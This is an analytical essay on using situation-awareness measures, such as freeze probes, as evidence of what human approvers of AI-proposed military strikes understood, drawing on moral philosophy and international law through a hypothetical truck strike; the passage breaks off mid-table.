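# Measuring operator situation awareness as evidence of the understanding responsibility requires

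## What an engagement approver does and what situation awareness means

Situation awareness is what a person has noticed, understood and anticipated about a changing situation at a given moment. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured it since the 1980s in people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. They pause a simulation and ask the operator what is going on, or ask while the work continues, and compare the answers with what was really happening. They mostly do this to find out whether a new display or a new degree of automation helps or hurts.

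Militaries now use software that proposes targets, and they require some of its operators to approve a strike before anyone fires. When a strike goes wrong, investigators and the relatives of the dead will want to know what the approver understood at the time. Measures of situation awareness look like a way to find out, although researchers developed them for a different purpose.

### The approver's place in a strike

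An engagement approver is the person whose consent a military needs before it uses a weapon on a proposed target. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes the usual way of classifying weapon systems by the human's role. A system with a human "in the loop", such as an engagement approver, applies force only after that person authorises it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts without prior authorisation, but a supervisor can override it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes. In the United States, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, the Maven Smart System helps frontline operators identify targets and sends those targets through the chain of command for approval.

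American policy on what the human must contribute is changing. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 "apparently" removed that requirement. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that in June a Senate committee adopted a measure intended to require "ultimate human responsibility". Both phrases presuppose that the human knows something, but neither specifies what.

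In a hypothetical case, a console proposes a strike on a truck beside a building. The screen shows a picture, a position on a map, a label that classifies the truck as a military vehicle, and a button. Before deciding, the approver has to find the truck, check whether the picture is current, ask what the label is based on, find out what the building is, consider how long the weapon will take to arrive and who will be nearby when it does, and judge whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. The approver then consents, refuses, or asks for more information.

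Software can take over parts of this work, but a person still has to judge its output. Kate Devitt, a University of Queensland researcher who writes on civilian harm by human-AI teams, examines the kinds of thinking that software may replace in targeting. When software classifies an object, a person must verify the label or have some reason to trust it. When software combines thermal images, locations and past movements into a theory of who is travelling and why, a person would need to know when this method tends to fail. Devitt argues that someone who cannot engage critically with these outputs is not informed enough to be responsible, whether in the loop or not.

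Suppose the approver consents, and the console records the consent with a name and the time, 14:07. One approver might have gone through every step above. Another might have seen a truck, trusted the label and approved. A third might have checked carefully but mistaken an old picture for a live one, and a fourth might have had doubts but approved anyway, with forty more proposals waiting. The log entry would be the same in each case, so it is evidence that someone consented but not of what that person understood.

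Witnesses made much the same point on 16 September 2026 to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. The hearing was on AI's human rights and humanitarian implications, according to the commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as Military Times reported. She added that in many scenarios the person who makes the final decision does not necessarily have enough information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that when AI speeds up the steps leading to a strike, it becomes hard to tell whether meaningful human discernment took place.

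Mysyshyn's remark about the button is a logical point that needs no data, but testimony cannot settle how often approvers actually lack information or time. The remark also does not imply that software always leaves the approver knowing less. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the same hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a Dutch policy note mainly about the risks, also acknowledges that decision-support systems can improve situational awareness and sometimes help protect civilians. One would have to measure whether a particular console improves a particular approver's situational awareness.

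### The three levels

Most measurement of situation awareness starts from a model by Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, which has three levels. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) explain it for people who test military equipment in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements of a situation. Level 2 is comprehension of what those elements together mean for the operator's goal. Level 3 is projection of what will happen next. For example, an air traffic controller perceives the identity and position of two aircraft, comprehends their intended courses and what the weather means for them, and projects whether the courses will cross. Once the controller acts, the situation changes and the cycle starts again.

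Under the model, the operator needs to know only the information critical to the task, as Green and her co-authors stress, so no list of facts makes up situation awareness in general. Testers draw up a list for each job through goal-directed task analysis, in which they interview experienced people about their goals, the decisions those goals involve, and what they need to know to make them. A real analysis of the approver's job would list far more than six items, but six are enough for the truck example.

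| Level | What the approver needs to know | One way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, perception | Where the truck is | Reading a map marker that lags behind the truck |
| Level 1, perception | How old the latest image is | Taking a nine-minute-old still for live video |
| Level 2, comprehension | Whether independent sources support the identification | Counting two reports that both rest on the same intercepted call |
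| Level 2, comprehension | Whether the building is protected | Seeing the building and not realising that it is a clinic |
| Level 3, projection | Whether the truck will reach a populated street before impact | Assuming that it will stay put |
| Level 3, projection | Who will be in the blast area | Counting the people in view now and no one who is about to arrive |

"Protected" here means that the law shields the building from attack, as it ordinarily does a hospital or a school. The six facts also depend on each other. An approver who is wrong about the age of the image may well be wrong about where the truck is, and will then be wrong about where it will be in two minutes. But Level 2 can fail even when Level 1 is perfect. An approver could recite both supporting reports word for word and still misunderstand the evidence by not noticing that the reports share one origin.

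A story that opened the September hearing shows the difference between the levels of situation awareness in a setting outside the control room. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom and were celebrating. Any soldier there could have reported the gun and the car correctly. Ellison's interpretation of the gunfire saved the two men, and it began with the look on one man's face, which an approver at a console may never see.

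Automation appears to reduce comprehension in particular. Green and colleagues cite an experiment by Endsley in which an operator monitoring an automated system had lower Level 2 awareness under full automation than under partial automation or none. This was one experiment with one kind of task, so the result may not hold for people who approve strikes, but it is a reason to ask approvers about more than positions and times.

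### Awareness, decision, performance and training

In Endsley's model, situation awareness informs a decision but is separate from it. An approver might have all six facts right, including that four people will be in the blast area, and still consent to a strike that no reasonable commander would think worth four lives. The approver would get a perfect score on a test of situation awareness despite making a bad decision. This is arguably the clearest case of answerability, since the approver knew what the strike would do and chose it.

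Situation awareness is also only loosely linked to performance. Green and her co-authors write that good awareness makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and they advise testers not to infer awareness from performance alone. The approver who trusted the label and approved the strike may have been lucky that the truck was military, the building was an empty warehouse, and the street stayed clear. A military that judged its approvers by results would count that strike as a success and learn nothing about what the approver knew. If the strike had instead harmed civilians, an investigator might make the same mistake by inferring from the casualties that the approver didn't understand the situation.

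Training is the easiest thing for an organisation to document, which may be why it is easy to offer as proof of understanding. A certificate shows that an approver has learned what protected buildings are and how the console works, but not that the approver noticed that a particular building was protected. In the situation awareness model, training and experience make perception, comprehension and projection more efficient, but they can also mislead, because experts tend to see what they expect. Green and colleagues give the example of air traffic controllers who miss that an aircraft's type does not match the one on its flight strip. Similarly, an approver who has seen two hundred correct labels in a month may be the least likely to question the next one.

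### Answerability, liability and blame

The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, a 2023 statement that Devitt draws on, separates five senses of "responsible": what caused the event, who is answerable for it, who is legally liable, whose duty it was to do something, and how trustworthy a person or organisation is. In the truck case, a person or thing can be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in the others. The approver's consent and the software's label both helped to cause the strike, but someone other than the approver probably had the duty to keep the list of protected buildings up to date.

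A person is answerable for a decision if they can rightly be asked to explain and justify it, whether or not blame or punishment follows. Liability is exposure to a legal consequence, such as a criminal penalty or an order to pay compensation. Blame is the judgement that a person was at fault. An approver who consented because the console marked a clinic as a warehouse may be answerable but neither liable nor to blame. It is fair to ask why they consented, and "the console showed a warehouse, and I had no way of checking" may be a complete answer.

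Blame requires more than answerability. On Devitt's account, a blameworthy person must have been aware of the situation, able to intervene, and free to decide. Someone whom others left badly informed is not to blame, unless their own actions caused the ignorance. Devitt does not draw a firm line between being answerable and being to blame, and whether ignorance also removes answerability is a question for philosophy and law. Her three conditions are close to the three things Mysyshyn said approvers may lack, but situation awareness covers only the first condition. An approver who knew that the building was a clinic but had no authority to refuse would score well on any test of awareness and still have had no control.

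These distinctions should be made before a strike goes wrong because, as Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*, blame for the failure of a complex automated system tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. Elish argues that this person protects the technological system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

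One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps that the plant needed. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made it worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. They had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout, so they got it wrong.

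If someone had paused events to question those operators, their answers about the water would have been wrong. Those answers could have been used to blame the operators for not understanding their own plant, or to defend them, since the layout of the control room shows that the plant had given them wrong information. The same goes for an approver who does not know how old the image is. Before anyone draws a conclusion about the approver, they need to know whether the console displayed the image's age and whether there was time to look.

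### Before an incident and after one

Before any strike, a military can put a group of approvers at the console, stage a series of proposals, and measure how many of them know the six facts when they press the button. Mysyshyn asked for testing along these lines, under realistic time pressure, with checks on whether operators can interrupt the system. Such a test would show what people in that role usually know. After a strike, the question is what one person knew at 14:07. Nobody will have questioned that person at the time, so investigators have to work from the remaining evidence. This makes it hard to say what any individual understood in a case such as the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the hearing that with more complex AI systems it can be difficult even to reconstruct how the software arrived at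 its recommendation.

If nine in ten approvers in the test noticed the age of the image, that is some reason to think the approver at 14:07 noticed it too, though that approver may have missed it. If only one in ten noticed, that is substantial evidence that the console presents the image's age poorly, and the military that fielded it would find it much harder to treat the approver's ignorance as a personal failing.

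## What an approver must know to be answerable

An approver who consented to the strike on the truck without noticing how old the image was lacked knowledge that mattered. Whether that is an excuse depends on what a person must know, or should have known, to be responsible for an act. Philosophers call this requirement the epistemic condition and usually pair it with a control condition, that the person acted freely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), they disagree about what a person must be aware of, what kind of awareness counts, and whether responsibility requires awareness at all.

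Most of them are writing about blame. The entry allows that different types of responsibility may have different epistemic conditions, and answerability plausibly has a less demanding one than blame. It is fair to ask approvers why they consented as long as they knew they were consenting to a strike on that truck. Whatever else they knew or didn't know belongs in their answer. An approver who thought the console was in training mode doesn't meet this condition. An investigator could ask how they came to think so, but not why they decided to kill the people in the truck, since they never made that decision. So ignorance rarely removes answerability, but it can affect how good the approver's answer is.

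### What a person has to be aware of

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. Philosophers have proposed four things John must be aware of before anyone can blame him, and each has a counterpart for the approver at the console.

To be answerable, an approver must know, among other things, what they are doing under a suitable description. If John presses a treadmill's start button, thinking it is a light switch, he knows that he is pressing a button but not that he is starting a treadmill. Likewise, an approver may know that they are approving a strike beside a building but not that the building is a clinic.

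John must also be aware of what makes the act wrong. Some philosophers think he has to believe that pressing the button is wrong. Others think he only has to believe that it will hurt Mary, even if he sees nothing wrong with hurting her. Questions about the six facts could show that an approver expected four people to be in the blast area, but not that the approver thought the strike was wrong. Someone trained to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage might sincerely think it wasn't.

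To blame someone for a consequence, Michael Zimmerman requires that they foresaw the kind of event that occurred, such as a broken arm, while other philosophers require only that they foresaw that someone might get hurt. This disagreement affects how to score an approver. Suppose an approver expects a blast to kill one passer-by, but it instead brings down a clinic wall and kills three patients. A test that compares answers with events would mark the projection as wrong. But if foreseeing harm to bystanders is enough, the approver foresaw enough to be to blame for all three deaths.

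Finally, Neil Levy argues that people are to blame only if they believed that they had alternatives and understood what those alternatives meant. Carolina Sartorio disagrees and thinks that someone can be to blame even if they knew they could not have done otherwise, as long as this knowledge played no part in their deliberation. If Levy is right, the six facts are incomplete, because an approver could get all of them right and still think that the only options were to consent now or lose the truck, unaware that the console could request a new image.

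### Lucky beliefs and beliefs out of mind

The word "epistemic" suggests that John needs knowledge, but several philosophers think that a true belief is enough. In Gideon Rosen's example, Dorfman wants to poison his wife and buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners. Dorfman isn't justified in believing the chemist, but this time the powder is arsenic, and his wife dies. His evidence was too poor for knowledge, yet he seems as much to blame as if he had known. The same would hold for an approver who believed a rumour that the building was a clinic, happened to be right, and consented.

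Luck matters more when approvers are defending themselves than when others are accusing them. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief to combat. In one of her cases, a combatant concludes that a person is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping them. The conclusion is correct, but the charity helps fighters too, so the combatant had no good reason to draw it. Devitt argues that the protection of civilians should not depend on luck. An approver who says "I checked that it was a military truck" therefore needs to have had good grounds, whereas an accuser who says "you believed it was a clinic" does not have to show that the approver's grounds were good. A test that records only whether answers match the facts can support the accusation, but the defence also needs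 some evidence of how the approver reached the answer.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person must have been consciously thinking about the relevant fact to be responsible. Zimmerman holds that they must, because people cannot act on a belief, or in spite of it, unless it is before their mind. The main objection is that this excuses too much. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food seems to be at fault, and people shouldn't be able to escape blame by taking care not to think. Many philosophers therefore count beliefs that a person holds without currently thinking about them. An approver's correct answer to a question about the situation is good evidence of awareness on their view but weaker evidence on Zimmerman's, because the approver may have called the fact to mind only when asked.

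### Ignorance that began with an earlier fault

Most philosophers agree that culpable ignorance, meaning ignorance that a person is to blame for, does not fully excuse. Holly Smith calls an act that produces such ignorance a "benighting act". An approver might commit one by hiding the field that gives the image's age, to tidy up the screen, or by skipping the briefing on delays in the video feed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this kind of responsibility derivative, because the person did not meet all the conditions for responsibility at the time of the harm but did meet them earlier. For example, a pilot who starts to take off without realising that the gust lock is still engaged is to blame if she is to blame for not knowing about the lock.

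Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy turn this idea into a sceptical argument. People can't choose what to believe, so they are to blame for a false belief only through something they did earlier that led to it. But blame for the earlier act has its own epistemic condition. If the approver hid the image-age field without realising that this was wrong, the blame moves back again to whatever left them unaware of that, and so on. The chain can end only at an act the person consciously believed was wrong when they did it. Zimmerman and Levy think such acts are rare. Rosen stresses how hard they are to identify, since someone who knowingly does wrong looks a lot like someone who has talked themselves into thinking it is fine. If they are right, most blame for ignorant wrongdoing is unwarranted.

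This argument is appealing because it seems unfair to blame people for failing to do something that, as far as they could tell, they had no good reason to do. If it is right, tests of situation awareness could provide grounds for excusing people but hardly ever for blaming them, because questions about trucks and buildings don't detect whether someone consciously believes they are doing wrong. Most philosophers conclude that the argument must go wrong somewhere, since it excuses so many people who seem plainly at fault, but they disagree about where.

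Alexander Guerrero denies that people must believe an act is wrong to be blameworthy for it. He thinks people should hold back when they are unsure how much harm they may do, so someone who notices that uncertainty and goes ahead can be to blame. This applies to the approver who had doubts about the truck but consented because forty more proposals were waiting.

William FitzPatrick thinks the chain can also end in a bad intellectual habit, such as laziness, arrogance or a lack of curiosity. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are acceptable because he has dismissed every challenge to them. Levy replies that such a man doesn't see his habits as vices, so from his own point of view he has no reason to correct them. An approver who thinks checking labels is a waste of time would be in much the same position.

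Matthew Talbert bases blame on the attitude that an act expresses. An approver who knows that there are families in the building, and consents because they think those lives don't count, is to blame even if they sincerely see nothing wrong in it. The standard objection is that this separates blame from what anyone could reasonably expect of the person. Talbert still requires awareness of the facts, so on his view a measure of whether the approver knew about the families would be directly relevant, but believing that the strike was morally acceptable would not excuse them.

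### When the approver could have known

None of this quite covers the ordinary lapse, in which a conscientious approver misses something. George Sher, Randolph Clarke and others whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry groups as "capacitarians" argue that people can be directly to blame for acting in ignorance if they should and could have known better, given the evidence, their opportunity to think about it, and their abilities. In Sher's example, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. The pick-up normally takes a few minutes, but this time a dispute keeps her inside for hours, and she forgets the dog. She bears it no ill will and did nothing wrong beforehand, yet many people would say she is to blame. Views that require awareness, bad attitudes or an earlier fault have trouble explaining why.

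Levy objects that noticing and remembering aren't under anyone's direct control, so whether Alessandra remembers the dog is partly a matter of chance, and nobody can reasonably be expected to be lucky. It is also hard to show that she could have remembered. Sher's test is whether she would have remembered in a suitable range of similar situations, but people can disagree about how wide that range should be. Clarke looks at how the person has done in similar situations before. But people may have an ability and often fail to use it because they don't care, or may have had it once and lost it.

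Measures of situation awareness are probably most useful to philosophers here. Suppose an approver went through twenty staged proposals at a realistic workload and noticed the age of the image in eighteen. That is good evidence that they could have noticed it at 14:07. If they noticed it in two, it would be hard to say that they could have been expected to. Neither result shows that they should have noticed, because that depends on the duties of the job. A result from a rested approver is also weak evidence of what they would notice in the eleventh hour of a shift.

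### Accounts written for weapons and AI oversight

Writers on military AI have mostly adopted these ideas without settling the disputes behind them. Devitt excuses badly informed people who did not cause their own ignorance. She reasons that militaries can put good people in situations where no one could decide well, and that society is then likely to punish them. She calls such people "cooked apples", as distinct from the "bad apples" who kill civilians on purpose.

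Devitt excuses people who lacked awareness and did nothing to prevent themselves from being informed, but she also counts recklessness and negligence as faults. She defines a reckless person as one who foresees harm and does nothing to prevent it, and a negligent person as one who does not consider the probable harm. An approver who has a clear screen and plenty of time but never thinks about who might be in the street is negligent by this definition, yet the excuse seems to cover them too. Devitt could reply that failing to look is itself an act that keeps a person uninformed. That would bring her view close to Sher's and Clarke's, and a low situation awareness score would then excuse much less than her wording suggests.

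*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is more permissive about what counts as understanding. Its tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys a system "understands or is in the position to understand" what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

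Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace responsibility on the model of the drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash goes back to the decision to drink, and extend the model from one person to many. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit's systems will let them do what they ought to do, but has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of those people failed, responsibility may go back to them. Designers in turn have to make the pilot's checking possible. The paper also cites a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders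 can assess all this just because a procedure requires them to.

The tracing condition would be a poor test of an individual approver, though, because a designer who understands the system could satisfy it while the approver understands almost nothing. It tests whether somebody has the right understanding, but doesn't identify that person.

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik makes awareness the first element of his framework and lists three ways a weapon's controller can lack it. The controller may not understand the system, may trust it too much, or may not know enough about the environment where it is operating. Questions about the six facts are aimed at the last failure. They may miss the other two, because when the software is right, an approver who accepts everything on the screen will give the same answers as one who has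 checked.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a cockpit gauge that always shows ten per cent more fuel than the tank holds. Crew members who know about the error can still use the gauge to tell how much fuel they have, but new crew members can't. An approver similarly needs to know how far to trust the console, so testers would have to ask approvers about the console as well as the truck.

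*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires overseers to have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", which it calls epistemic access. An overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what the risks are, how to intervene, and what an intervention would do. A person is morally responsible if and only if they have this knowledge, the power to change the outcome, and control over their own actions. The overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about some aspects, so long as they know enough to do the job.

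Sterz and her colleagues leave "sufficient" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a hiring tool require different amounts of knowledge. That is reasonable in a general account, but it means the definition sets no pass mark. Knowing four facts out of six might be enough if the missing two were minor, and knowing five might not be if the missing one was the clinic. The definition also has no clause for culpable ignorance. An approver who deliberately hid the image-age field would lack epistemic access at 14:07, so to account for their culpability one would have to apply the definition to the moment they hid it.

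### Knowledge spread across several people

In practice, the approver may rely on an analyst who looked at the pictures and a commander who set the mission. Miller (2025) argues that people in these roles act jointly. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies close-up images and concludes that he is, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Miller calls studying the images an epistemic action, one whose purpose is knowledge, and the operator's shot depends on it. Each person is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the killing.

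An approver may not need to know every fact personally. It may be enough to know that a competent analyst has made an independent judgement. Miller thinks analysts have a duty to provide one, and to resist over-relying on the software's selections. But if the analyst's two supporting reports rest on the same intercepted call, and only the analyst knows it, the approver's comprehension is wrong, partly because the analyst hasn't told them. Testing only the approver would wrongly attribute the failure to the approver alone.

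Miller also argues that institutions can close gaps in responsibility by redesigning roles, because a person who takes on a role takes on its moral duties. Where many people each contribute a little to a very bad and avoidable outcome, there may be grounds for holding the unit or institution criminally liable, with each member punished according to their contribution. The case is strong when no single person knew enough to be to blame but the organisation could easily have arranged for someone to know. Devitt draws a similar conclusion from the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that militaries tend to attribute civilian deaths to individuals when the causes lie in rules of engagement and standard procedures.

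Devitt acknowledges the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt and so cannot be a moral agent. A more practical problem with Miller's proposal is that assigning a duty to a role does not give its occupant the time or information to carry it out. A military could write "verifies protected buildings" into the approver's job description and leave the console unchanged. The approver would then still be in the crumple zone that Elish describes, taking the blame for failures they had little control over, but with the duty now in writing.

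### Legal standards

The legal standard for knowledge varies with the charge. The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" for a crime unless it provides otherwise. Article 30 defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists, or that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read those words as requiring virtual certainty about the consequence. An approver who thought only that there might be people in the clinic would not meet that standard.

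Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility "only if it negates the mental element required by the crime". The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. If a charge depends on knowing that the building was a clinic, an approver who honestly took it for a warehouse has a defence, however careless they were. A court can still infer knowledge from what the approver was shown, so a plain label on the screen would make the mistake hard to believe. Not realising that the conduct is a crime is generally no defence, which is closer to Talbert's view than to Rosen's.

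Under Article 8 of the Rome Statute, it is a crime to launch an attack "in the knowledge that" it will cause incidental harm to civilians that is "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage anticipated. A footnote in the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes, which spells out each offence, adds that the accused must personally have made that value judgement, and that judges must evaluate it on the information available to the accused at the time. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the approver expected the harm and thought it clearly excessive. Measures of situation awareness are relevant to whether the approver expected the harm, but not to whether the approver judged it excessive.

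Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions imposes a duty of care on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which would seem to include anyone whose consent is necessary. They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. States commonly take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The duty concerns what approvers do, not what they believe, so an approver who never looked could breach it even if the truck turned out to be military. Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, and a failure to verify is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute.

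Courts judge commanders by what they could have known at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him there. They did not come as he feared, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. In its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal used a more objective test, asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the accused's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under that test, four figures visible on the console count against the approver even if the approver never saw them.

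National law often punishes less culpable states of mind, such as recklessness and negligence. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have drawn, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligence as failing to notice such a risk when one should have. American military law also punishes neglect of duty. The Rome Statute contains a should-have-known standard in Article 28, but it applies to commanders whose subordinates commit crimes, so it would be more relevant to the approver's superior.

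No dedicated treaty sets out what users of autonomous weapons have to understand. In 2018 the UN's group of governmental experts recorded that delegations thought an operator would need to know the weapon's characteristics, have assurance that it suits its environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious and lawful decisions (quoted in Devitt 2021). By November 2026 the group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal nature, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). A review conference that month gave the experts another two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The talks concern weapons whose users may not know which target the weapon will strike. An approver sees a proposed target, so it is reasonable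 to expect them to know more about it than those users do.

### Matching a standard to a measure

Suppose a test stops the console at 14:07 and the approver who trusted the label gets one of the six facts right. The low score is evidence of ignorance, so it would help the approver answer a charge that requires knowledge. But it would support a charge of neglect if the age of the image was on the screen, the approver had two minutes to read it, and most approvers do read it.

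Another approver might answer all six questions correctly. If they took every answer from the software without checking, they may still have failed to verify the target. They may not have known that they could ask for another image. Or the six facts may describe a lawful strike on an isolated truck, in which case the approver is answerable and can justify approving it. A score is evidence for or against someone only when judged against a standard, and standards differ in what they require.

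| Standard | What a measure would have to show | In the truck case |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy on blame | A conscious belief that the act was wrong | The approver was thinking "I shouldn't approve this", or thought so earlier when hiding the image-age field |
| Guerrero on blame; recklessness in law | A risk noticed | The approver suspected that the picture was old and consented without checking |
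| Sher and Clarke on blame; negligence in law | A fact that the approver could and should have found | The image's age was on the screen, there was time to read it, and this approver usually does |
| Devitt on blame | Facts held in mind, or an act by which the approver kept themselves ignorant | The approver knew about the clinic, or had switched off the map layer that marks protected buildings |
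| Tracing condition | Understanding of the system and of one's own responsibility, held by or within reach of at least one person | The approver, a commander or a designer could have known how often the label is wrong |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to avert it | The approver knew that the truck was nearing a busy street and that refusing would stop the strike |
| Miller on joint responsibility | What each person in the chain knew, and what their role required them to find out | The analyst knew that both reports rested on one call, and the approver knew only that there were two reports |
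| Rome Statute, Articles 30 and 32 | A fact held in mind, or a consequence regarded as virtually certain | The approver knew that the building was a working clinic and that the blast would hit it |
| Rome Statute, Article 8, on excessive harm | Expected harm held in mind, and a judgement that it was clearly excessive | The approver expected four civilian deaths and thought that far too many for one truck |
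| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Facts that the approver could feasibly have found, and the steps taken to find them | A newer image was available within a minute, and the approver did or did not request it |
| Reasonable commander | The information available, and what a reasonable person would have expected from it | The console showed four people near the truck, whether or not the approver counted them |

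## Freeze probes, which stop the task to question the operator

Several of those standards depend on what an approver had in mind at a particular moment. In a simulation, an experimenter can pause the task at that moment, blank the screens and ask the operator questions, a method called a freeze probe. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s and used to compare cockpit designs for fighter aircraft.

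Endsley stops the task to question operators because people are bad at recalling what they thought earlier. In a chapter of *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce, she argues that people who fill in a questionnaire after a mission generalise and rationalise, and soon forget an early misperception once they have seen what was really happening. An approver who learns at 14:09 that the building was a clinic may believe by 14:30 that they had suspected it all along.

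### From an expert's goals to a list of questions

Testers derive the questions from interviews they hold for a goal-directed task analysis. As Green and colleagues explain, the analyst arranges the results in a hierarchy and sorts the information into the three levels of situation awareness. For an approver, one branch might start with the goal of avoiding unlawful harm to civilians and lead to the decision whether the expected harm is acceptable. To make that decision, the approver has to perceive the people and buildings near the truck, comprehend that one of the buildings is protected, and project who will be there when the weapon lands.

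The tester then turns each need into a query, a question whose answer a computer or an expert can score. Endsley had pilots give an aircraft's altitude by marking a scale from zero to 70,000 feet. She prefers scales and categories to open questions because a prompt helps people retrieve what they know. One of her sets for fighter pilots had 26 queries.

Developing queries takes a lot of work, and reusing existing ones can save some of it. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, a guide from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, comes with a database of queries for fields that include aviation, health care and the military. But a query that suits a platoon leader may leave out what an approver most needs to know.

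### Running the simulation

Endsley gives detailed instructions in a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), which Garland and Endsley edited. Participants practise first, and three to five freezes are usually enough. The tester tells them to do their job as they normally would and to treat the questions as secondary. The freezes come at random times so that participants can't spot a pattern and prepare. However, Endsley advises against stopping in the first few minutes, before people have built up a picture of the situation, or twice within a minute.

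When the simulation stops, the screens go blank and everyone answers the queries at the same time, without talking. If there are too many queries for one stop, the computer selects some at random. Endsley encourages people to guess, because experienced operators rely on assumptions in real decisions too. After a fixed time, such as two minutes, the simulation resumes whether or not they have finished.

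Participants should answer even the questions that seem irrelevant. An approver who mistakes the clinic for a warehouse will see no point in a question about protected buildings, but the tester needs that answer more than any other. And if testers asked only about the most important facts, participants would learn from the questions where to look next.

The computer logs the true values at each freeze, and an observer with full information judges whatever the computer cannot check. An answer is correct if it falls within a tolerance band around the true value. Endsley suggests that the band for an aircraft's groundspeed might be ten miles an hour. Skipped queries count as wrong, and queries that the tester did not ask are left out. The tester calculates the percentage of correct answers to each query under each condition, such as an old console and a new one, and then checks whether the difference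 is larger than chance would produce. Endsley has found 30 to 60 answers to each query per design to be adequate.

The method needs a simulation, or something close to one. Endsley thinks a tester might question one pilot in flight while another takes the controls, but only with extreme caution. One team showed people videotapes of a nuclear control room and stopped the tape to question them. Endsley points out that people who only watch a situation may know it differently from people who control it. This matters less for approvers, whose job is mostly watching.

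### The truck strike with three freezes

Suppose a military stages the truck strike in a simulator. The session starts at 13:57 on the simulated clock and lasts fifteen minutes. The truck stays parked beside a clinic throughout. The console shows one still drone image of the scene, taken at 13:58, and two reports that the truck is military, both based on the same intercepted call. A map layer marks protected buildings, but the approver has to switch it on. The computer picks 14:02, 14:05 and 14:07 for the freezes, and each freeze is long enough for all six queries. The table gives the approver's answers, with the truth in brackets.

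| Query | Counts as correct | 14:02 | 14:05 | 14:07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: Where is the truck? | Within 50 metres | 20 metres out | 35 metres out | 15 metres out |
| Level 1: How old is the latest image? | Within one minute | 4 minutes (4) | 6 minutes (7) | 8 minutes (9) |
| Level 2: How many independent sources identify the truck as military? | Exact number | One (one) | One (one) | One (one) |
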